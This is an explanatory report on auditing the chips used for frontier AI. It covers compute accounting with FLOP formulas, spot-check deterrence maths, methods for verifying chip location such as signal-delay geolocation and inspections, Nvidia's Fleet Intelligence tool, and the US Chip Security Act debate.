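# Auditing how advanced AI chips and systems are developed and used: what can be measured and verified

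## What does an audit of AI computing have to establish?

An audit of AI computing is an outside check on how a company or government uses the chips that train and run advanced AI models. The operator, which controls the chips, makes claims about how many it has, where they are, and what work they have done, and the auditor tests those claims. Much of the technical literature calls the operator the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier", terms from computer security. The auditor may be a regulator examining a domestic company, an export agency tracking chips it allowed abroad, or an inspectorate acting for rival states under a treaty. Such audits may be possible because frontier models, the most capable of their day, need so many chips for so long.

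### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks and installed in a data centre. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do a narrower range of work, mainly multiplying large matrices. High-bandwidth memory sits very close to the processor. It keeps the processor from idling while it waits for data, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). Fast links join thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one job.

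The research group Epoch AI measures clusters in H100-equivalents, a unit that its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. By Epoch AI's count, the record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

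A model is a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. To use a language model, a computer splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer predicts the next token. This is the forward pass, and running a finished model this way is called inference. Training starts with the same forward pass, but on text whose next token the developer already has, so the software can measure how far off the prediction was. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and an update moves every weight a little in that direction. A large training run repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens.

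The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the layer's weights and one to carry the error back to the layer before, which makes another 4. So, roughly:

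training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the rule. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, but in a large model attention requires more computation than the rest of the model only when the input exceeds about 64,000 tokens. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the rule counts only those weights.

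Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the figure used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring training runs. Real jobs run below this peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, meaning 40 per cent of the peak rate, one H100 would need about 2,850 years, and 20,000 of them would need 52 days. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP and would occupy the same 20,000 chips for nearly two years.

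Rather than wait that long, developers buy more and better chips. They have also let runs grow longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year according to Epoch AI. The group estimates that runs should last no more than about nine months, because a developer who starts later gets better hardware and algorithms. An auditor can therefore expect a frontier run to occupy a very large site for weeks or months.

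### From location to properties

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to build audits around computing power. Frontier work requires it, its hardware fills large buildings, and it comes in countable quantities. A government can withhold it, unlike an algorithm that is already public. Few firms control it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

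Some claims about AI computing are harder to verify than others. A chip's location is the easiest, because an inspector can go and check the chip's serial number. The amount of computing it has done is harder to establish, though its peak rate multiplied by the hours available gives an upper limit. The kind of work it did, or its workload, is harder still, because the same chip can train a model, serve one to customers or simulate the climate. To establish *which* model the operator trained or served, the auditor has to tie an output to one particular set of weights, which is usually the operator's most valuable secret.

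The hardest claim to establish is that the model has some required property, such as giving no real help to someone building a biological weapon. Full access would not settle the matter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers themselves find many properties of their models difficult to verify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development, writes in a 2026 *Summary* of its work on treaty verification that capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

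Proving the easier claims doesn't prove the harder ones. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit looks the same from the outside as training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and only the code and data differ. He compares this to uranium enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, run longer and in another configuration, bomb material, so inspectors couldn't tell which was being made just by counting centrifuges.

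### Declared and undeclared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the auditor's task in a way that later work has taken up. Operators first declare their chips and what they did with them. The auditor then has four things to check:

- that the models and outputs came about as the operator declared;
- that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require;
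- that the operator made no large undeclared use of the data centres the auditor knows about;
- that no hidden data centres, or large scattered stocks of chips, exist.

If all four hold, every large use of AI chips complies with the rules. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips over several months. The scheme does not cover smaller uses, partly because policing them would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

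A hypothetical operator has 20,000 H100s in one data centre, about a seventy-fifth of Colossus 2. It declares that over the past quarter 12,000 chips trained the 400-billion-parameter model described above, 7,000 served an older model to customers, and 1,000 stood idle awaiting repair. At 40 per cent utilisation, the training run takes 87 days on 12,000 chips.

The operator's account of the training run could be false. The operator may have trained on different data than it listed, or used some of the 7,000 "serving" chips to train something else. But an operator can also break the rules without lying. It might submit its real dataset, which contains prohibited biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices, or openly serve a model that never received the required approval. An auditor needs evidence of what the chips did to detect a false account, and tests of the model and data to detect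 violations by an operator that reports truthfully. Those tests mean little until the auditor knows that the tested model is the one the operator uses.

The auditor also has to account for the 1,000 idle chips, a twentieth of the fleet, which were written off as broken. If they had in fact run for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would have done about 3.1×10²⁴ FLOP. That would have been enough to train PaLM, Google's flagship language model and a frontier model in 2022, for which Shavit lists 2.56×10²⁴ FLOP. To address this, the auditor uses compute accounting, which means adding up the work it has verified and comparing the total with what all 20,000 chips could have done.

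The operator may also own more than the 20,000 chips it declared. Another 5,000 could be in a warehouse rented by a subsidiary, or in an unlisted room of the same building. Meters on the declared chips would not detect the others, so the auditor has to rely on sales records, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Baker and colleagues treat a whole regime as roughly as strong as the weakest of these four checks, because a sensible cheat takes the route where detection is least likely. If three checks would each expose a violation 95% of the time and the search for hidden sites only 20% of the time, the operator would hide a site and face a 20% chance of detection. The exception is an operator that splits its violation into small parts, such as a few spare chips in one place and a small secret site in another. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the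 threshold for each check at half the amount that the rules are meant to catch.

Much technical work covers only part of what an audit has to establish. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) designs a device that records all traffic in and out of a known data centre, but leaves hidden sites out of scope. This gap is less serious than the weakest-part rule suggests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that under an agreement the big clusters would very likely be known and hidden ones would have to be small, so a violator would still want time on the monitored machines. However, the violator could develop new algorithms in secret and use them at the hidden site.

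Some audits need only part of the scheme. For example, a developer that wants to show it ran a particular safety test on a particular model does not need to prove anything about warehouses.

### The operator who cheats only in secret

How much checking is enough depends on the kind of adversary the auditor expects. Cryptographers had long worked with two kinds. A "semi-honest" adversary follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees, and a "malicious" one may do anything. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, found protection against semi-honest adversaries too weak for many purposes and protection against malicious ones too slow to be practical. They proposed a model in between, the covert adversary, who will cheat but does not want to get caught. They thought this model fit much of business, politics and diplomacy.

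A protocol against such an opponent only has to expose any attempt to cheat with at least some probability ε, called the deterrence factor. The basic protocol is a spot check. One party prepares two scrambled versions of a calculation, and the other opens one at random, with an even chance of finding a rigged version. If there are ten versions and the other party opens nine, the chance is nine in ten.

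Shavit applied the idea to AI chips, and it explains why random checks are useful. If a fraction *p* of the operator's records is false and the auditor checks *k* records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks will expose the misreporting with 96 per cent confidence, however many records there are. For the imaginary operator with 1,000 misused chips out of 20,000, 59 random inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip. That assumes an inspector can tell a misused chip from a properly used one, and most of the technical difficulty is in telling them apart.

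Large violations are easier to find than small ones. Shavit calculated how many chips an auditor would have to inspect each year at an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90 per cent chance of catching an illegal run within 30 days of its end, assuming every chip occasionally saved a trace of the model in its memory. The auditor would have to inspect 24,300 chips for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but 60 for a run of 1.27×10²⁶ FLOP. Longer violations are also easier to find. A monthly check with a 30 per cent chance of noticing a violation will, if the months are independent, catch 88 per cent of violations that last six months.

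An operator may still cheat if it thinks the risk is worth taking, and Aumann and Lindell say their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. If the operator gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* when caught, and ε is the chance of being caught, it has reason to comply only when ε*L* is greater than (1 − ε)*G*. At ε = 0.3, the loss must be more than 2.3 times the gain. The operator also cannot be free to refuse inspection. Shavit would treat refusal as an indication of guilt, as financial auditors do.

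### Regulators, exporters and rival states

*G* and *L* differ widely between kinds of audit. A domestic regulator has the easiest job. It can demand records, for example to check whether a training run crossed a legal FLOP threshold, and it can bring civil or criminal penalties. MIRI expects domestic companies to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law than states, and considers some tools designed for treaties excessive for auditing companies.

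Export controls are harder to audit because the chips have left the country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides the work of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) into three questions: whether the chips are still where the licence allows, who is actually using them, and for what. US law still applies to the chips abroad, but a seller is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless the seller knew of the plan, and BIS is short of money and up-to-date technology. The paper therefore proposes that exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking, though no accreditation system exists yet.

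They also require less of a check than a treaty would, because a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even though some evaders will accept the expense. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone. One defendant also allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

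Almost every assumption behind an audit is less reliable between rival states. The operator may have government hackers and a say in how its chips are made. A government can also order several firms to lend a few chips each to one forbidden run, so that an audit of any single firm finds little. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool, and estimates that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That number looks manageable, but the covert-adversary assumption, that a state won't cheat if it expects to be caught, is shakier. A state that believes advanced AI will decide the balance of power may think the gain outweighs any penalty. It may then cheat even if it is likely to be caught, or leave the agreement. The audit would still be useful if it warned the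 other side early enough.

In an audit between two states, neither will let the other's inspectors near its model weights, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. One possible solution is for the hardware to attest to what it has computed without revealing the contents. The experts cited by the board disagreed about whether this could work between states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

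## How can an auditor count AI chips and confirm where they are?

To check the hypothetical operator's 20,000 H100s, an auditor has to start with the seller's sales records, because counting the chips in the hall wouldn't show whether the seller had shipped 25,000. The auditor then looks for each chip sold, or for a random sample, by serial number. The number sold and the number found don't always match. Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI summarises it, suggests that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

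Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check a chip's location that BIS, the US export control agency, could start using within about a year. The ratings are their judgement, not test results. A "high" rating means that even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would find the method difficult to evade.

| Method | What a good result shows | Effectiveness | Access to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | The papers for a sample of chips agree | Low | Not invasive |
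| On-site inspection | The right serial numbers are in the building that day | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | The machines in view have stayed put | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Guided video tour | The sampled chips appear where staff are filming | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Return request | The chip could reach a US office in a day or two | High | Relatively invasive |
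| Signal delay | A working chip is within some distance of a known server | High | Not invasive |

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University rates only signal delay and physical inspection as the most feasible methods. Signal delay would be the routine check, and inspectors would follow up on its leads.

### Registries and shipping papers

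BIS already holds part of the sales record. Licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but they show total shipments over the years rather than what is on a site today. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep inventory logs, but data centres with BIS's "validated end user" status must keep them and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to record chips' serial numbers and owners in one central registry, so that contradictions between reports show up, such as two companies claiming the same chip. A registry alone can't prove where a chip is, because it contains only what people reported, and any unreported resale makes it wrong. Avellar and Grunewald don't estimate what the registry would cost. Diplomacy is probably a harder problem than funding, since the registry will include re-exports from third countries only if foreign firms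 and governments cooperate.

CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even as it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If the responsibility passed to each new owner instead, smugglers would have to report their own smuggled chips.

Checking shipping papers takes little extra work, since companies produce them anyway and software can do much of the reading. The auditor picks some chips at random and traces each one through its papers. It first compares the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use. Then it uses the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving log to check that the goods moved as declared. The chain of sales can be long. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or from server builders such as Dell or Super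 Micro, while others buy from small resellers that get their stock from a few big distributors.

Paperwork that is in order is decent evidence that a US company didn't sell directly to a prohibited customer, but much weaker evidence of where the chips went next. Grunewald's Transformer article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual scheme, in which a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Every document up to the relabelling may be genuine. To trace the chips after that, an auditor needs a foreign company's records, which the company may have forged and may not have to hand over.

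### Inspectors and cameras

Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends inspectors its inventory, a map of the racks, the receiving logs and the names of the staff who will guide them. The inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the inventory and take timestamped photographs. A visit can be useful even without a registry, because an inspector who knows roughly how many chips a company bought can tell if a building is too small to hold them. Inspections are labour-intensive because inspectors have to travel and each visit covers one building on one day, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports.

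The Super Micro indictment describes how such a visit can go wrong. Prosecutors accuse the defendants, including a company executive, of diverting Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI values at $2.5 billion, through an intermediary that sent the servers on to China. Replicas allegedly took their place, and an inspector who read only the stickers would not discover that they didn't work.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors take simple precautions, such as comparing the guides' credentials with the names they received in advance, looking for tampering on the labels, and probing the equipment to check that it runs. For stronger proof, they suggest switching on a chip and having it sign a random number that the inspector has just generated. An advanced AI chip contains its own secret key for signing, which an empty case with a sticker lacks. This test takes longer than reading labels, so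 they would screen chips by serial number and confirm them by signature. A valid signature shows that the genuine chip replied, but doesn't by itself show that the chip is in the room. To establish that, the inspector could disconnect the server from outside networks or time the reply.

Video lets auditors inspect a site without travelling to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and the UN Special Commission used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald propose that each camera authenticate itself with a key stored in its hardware, and that a second camera film anyone who interferes with it. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, a member of staff can carry a camera around the building while the auditor tells them which rack to go to, which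 server to open and what code to hold up. The instructions have to be unpredictable because software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time.

Unpredictable instructions don't help against a physical fake, because a replica good enough to deceive an inspector in the room would also deceive one watching by video. Cameras and inspectors also cover only the places someone has chosen to inspect. The IAEA's heavy early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to notice Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

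### Asking for a chip back

The auditor can also have owners send in chips for inspection. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from the registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. A missed deadline or signs of tampering would lead to an investigation.

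Data centres already remove chips from working servers when they develop faults. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips a year for this reason. At that rate, an operator with 20,000 chips would replace 90 a year. Randomly checking 59 chips, which would very probably expose 1,000 missing ones, would add noticeably to those 90 removals but involve only 0.3 per cent of the fleet. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock while the originals are away.

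Most of the cost would fall on the embassies, which would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a chip with a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They rate the method as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than signal delay. CSET's caution seems right for small numbers of chips. Shenzhen is about four hours' flight from Singapore, so an organised smuggler might be able to retrieve one chip in time. Retrieving dozens at once from working racks in China would be much harder. Each return is also evidence about only one chip on one date, so the auditor has to start again for the next check.

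### Timing a reply

Signal delay turns the signed reply into a location check that a computer can repeat whenever it likes. It works in four steps:

1. A landmark server, in a place the auditor knows, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. This is the challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. A valid one identifies the chip, and because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
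4. The auditor converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark, whatever route the signal took. Light travels only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal travelled in fibre all the way.

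The chip spent some of the 10 milliseconds signing. If the auditor could be sure that signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, it could subtract them, and the limits would shrink to 1,200 and 800 km. Otherwise, it should keep the wider limits.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can rule places out. A 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is nearly 2,000 km away, along with the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, or 3,000 km by fibre, and Shenzhen is within both distances. But the chip may still be in the right building in Singapore, behind a congested link or a cable that takes a roundabout route. Because many things can delay a signal, a slow reply can't confirm that the chip is in any particular place, and an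 auditor would repeat the test and keep the shortest time.

An operator also gains little by delaying its replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that delay only widens the area where the chip might be, and an area that covers half the globe is itself a reason to investigate.

With several landmarks, the auditor can draw a circle around each and look for the chip in the area where the circles overlap. The number of landmarks needed depends on geography. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip's reply arrived within about a millisecond. Avellar and Grunewald would place landmarks most densely around countries with a high risk of diversion.

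Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small disturbances matter. This is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. GPS is far more precise, but its signals often fail to get through a data centre's walls and are easier to falsify.

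The equipment isn't expensive. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware, the chip's built-in software, at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, which Transformer reports as 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each. The upper end is half a per cent of the value of the chips in the Super Micro case. The summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is probably the safer guide for a system that needs staff and has to work in many countries. Renting servers could save money; a demonstration with Nvidia H100s used Google's cloud.

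### Chips that don't reply

A chip being shipped has no power or network connection, so signal delay can't locate it. This is a serious gap, because Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. The method works only after somebody installs the chip and connects it to a landmark, and a smuggler's customer has no reason to do that.

When chips don't reply, the auditor needs the registry to know which ones are missing. If the registry shows that a Malaysian company took delivery of 2,000 chips in March and none has replied by June, the auditor has a lead but not yet proof of a violation. The chips may be in storage, broken, or in a data centre that the owner keeps off the internet for security. Someone has to check in person, so CSET pairs the method with inspections. It expects the method to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, not to settle cases.

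Checking location by signal delay also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary who has the chip might extract the key and compromise the check. They propose recognising a chip by its hardware fingerprint instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. An attacker could also interfere with the network or take over a landmark, so the landmarks need as much protection as the chips.

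In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an expert describes an approach without landmarks, in which systems repeatedly check that nearby systems are still present, so a thief would have to move them all together. The auditor learns that the machines are still together but not where they are. This is less intrusive, but it would not detect a buyer diverting an entire shipment.

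The two 2026 studies also differ on who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD do it. CSET would use a BIS-certified third party to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker that ran the landmarks would be looking for violations among its own customers.

### Nvidia's tracking software

For now, the chip maker runs this monitoring. Nvidia introduced a free tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and says it monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool displays an owner's chips around the world, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically. It assesses location using server readings and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

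Fleet Intelligence was initially optional for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs ("neoclouds") to use the tool. The records will be used in BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or total number of installed chips, so nobody can work out what share the 100,000 represents. It also cites a report that the signed replies work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If so, this part of the system would not cover the hypothetical operator's H100s, even though the H100 demonstration showed that older chips can send such replies. A chip's location also doesn't identify its user, because a customer in another country can rent the chip over the internet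 while it stays where the licence says it is.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. Members of both parties sponsored a House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a signal-delay check, but periodic on-site audits would also qualify.

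Supporters see this flexibility as a strength. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, notes that on-site audits suit data centres kept off the internet. CSET also recommends letting companies choose their method at first, so that BIS can see what works before requiring a particular one.

Others think the bill is too lenient on operators. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the word "periodic" because an operator that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out first. Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the Super Micro case makes it more urgent. Commerce could comply with the bill by relying on audits alone, and the replicas in that case allegedly defeated audits.

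The chip industry objected that the technology might not work. In a July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026 the SIA described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*.

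Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass, Nvidia's people put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked. But less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require a whole class of customers to use location software. That makes it hard to call location checks "infeasible", at least for recent chips with a network connection. "Untested" is fairer, because a demonstration and an optional tool both involve owners who are willing to let someone find their chips.

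Chip tracking has raised security concerns. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the company's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. Locating a chip by measuring signal delay requires neither, and it gives no access to the data on the chip.

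The CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A suspicious customer may notice this difference, and may also notice that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and could not connect without one.

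Critics fear that such suspicion will lose American companies business. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that the bill could do more harm than good, and Transformer raises the possibility that foreign buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. IAPS expects the opposite, because a government that can check where chips are has less need to ban exports to whole countries. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, had a reaction that fits the IAPS view. He told Martin that new US licensing rules were already slowing down honest customers there, and that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. His reaction is evidence from only one seller in one market, and doesn't show how buyers in China, whom the rules are meant to keep out, would respond.

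The politics have changed faster than the technical argument. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence authorisation act. This was his first public support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

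*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a plan in the defence authorisation bill that would tell the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If inventory monitoring is enough, an exporter might be able to comply by keeping an accurate list. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The bill has a good chance of passing, since Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, it was not yet law, and congressional leaders had not released the final text.

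## How much computing can usage records show, and what does the total mean?

An auditor who has found all 20,000 of the hypothetical operator's chips knows how much computing they could have done, but not how much they did. For a first estimate, the auditor can use records that companies keep anyway. Cloud providers log who had which chips and for how long so that they can bill customers, and they use the same data to tune their services and catch fraud. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods, and counts the use of these records among those available to regulators today.

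| Record | Who usually holds it | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster allocation log | Cloud provider, or the owner of the chips | Number and type of chips in each job, with start and end times |
| Bill | Cloud provider and its customer | Chip-hours that the customer paid for |
| Utilisation readings | Whoever administers the machines | Share of the peak rate that a job reached |
| Power readings | Data-centre operator and electricity supplier | Roughly how busy the chips were |
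| Training log | Developer | Size of the model and number of training tokens |

Usage records are incomplete because a company that trains on its own chips has no cloud bill, and a cloud provider has records only of its own customers. The figures also come from the companies under audit. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

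### From chip-hours to FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald give the formula for turning these records into an amount of computing:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. If all 20,000 H100s ran for that long at 40 per cent of a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they did

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP.

The number of chips and the active seconds come from the logs, and an inspector can check the chip count in person. Utilisation is much harder to pin down. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have written the code. When a provider hasn't measured it, Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider use a default figure or infer the computing from power consumption. The choice of default makes a large difference:

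| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total for the quarter |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 7.8×10²⁵ FLOP |

All three assumptions are plausible for a site that mostly trains models, but each increase of ten percentage points adds 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP to the total, which is more than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Measured utilisation can also mislead, because some software defines it as the share of time a chip was active, regardless of how fast it was working.

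The peak rate depends on the number format. The figure of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of the work. If the operator trained in 8-bit numbers and still reached 40 per cent of the peak, the quarter's total would be 1.2×10²⁶, but the log of chip-hours would be the same, so the auditor also needs to know the format. In an audit between states, the auditor may also suspect the chip's maker of understating the chip's performance to help the operator. To check this, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones, or removing its layers and scanning them.

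Despite these uncertainties, the formula sets a firm upper limit. At 100 per cent utilisation in 16-bit numbers, the chips could have done at most 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP in the quarter. If a rule prohibits runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, the chip count alone is enough to show that this site can't have completed one in that time.

### Estimating from the model

A developer can also estimate the computing from the model's design. The European Commission (2025) describes both approaches in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The "hardware-based" approach estimates computing from the chips used and how long they ran, while the "architecture-based" approach calculates how many operations the model's design requires. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the usual architecture-based formula is 6 × parameters × tokens.

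Both approaches give 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP for the operator's 400-billion-parameter model, if the 12,000 chips averaged 40 per cent utilisation over the 87 days.

Real estimates rarely match so closely. One common reason is recomputation. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results that the backward pass will need. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, it adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token to the usual 6, and the chips would do 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train the same model on the same data.

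Engineers therefore distinguish two kinds of utilisation. "Model FLOP utilisation" counts only the operations that the model requires, while "hardware FLOP utilisation" also counts repeated operations. With full recomputation, a job at 40 per cent by the first measure is at 53 per cent by the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example with a wider gap, in which an operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP but its chips perform 1.5×10²⁵. Repeating the full forward pass once would add only a third to the declared figure, so an auditor who found that the chips had done half as much again should ask what else they were doing.

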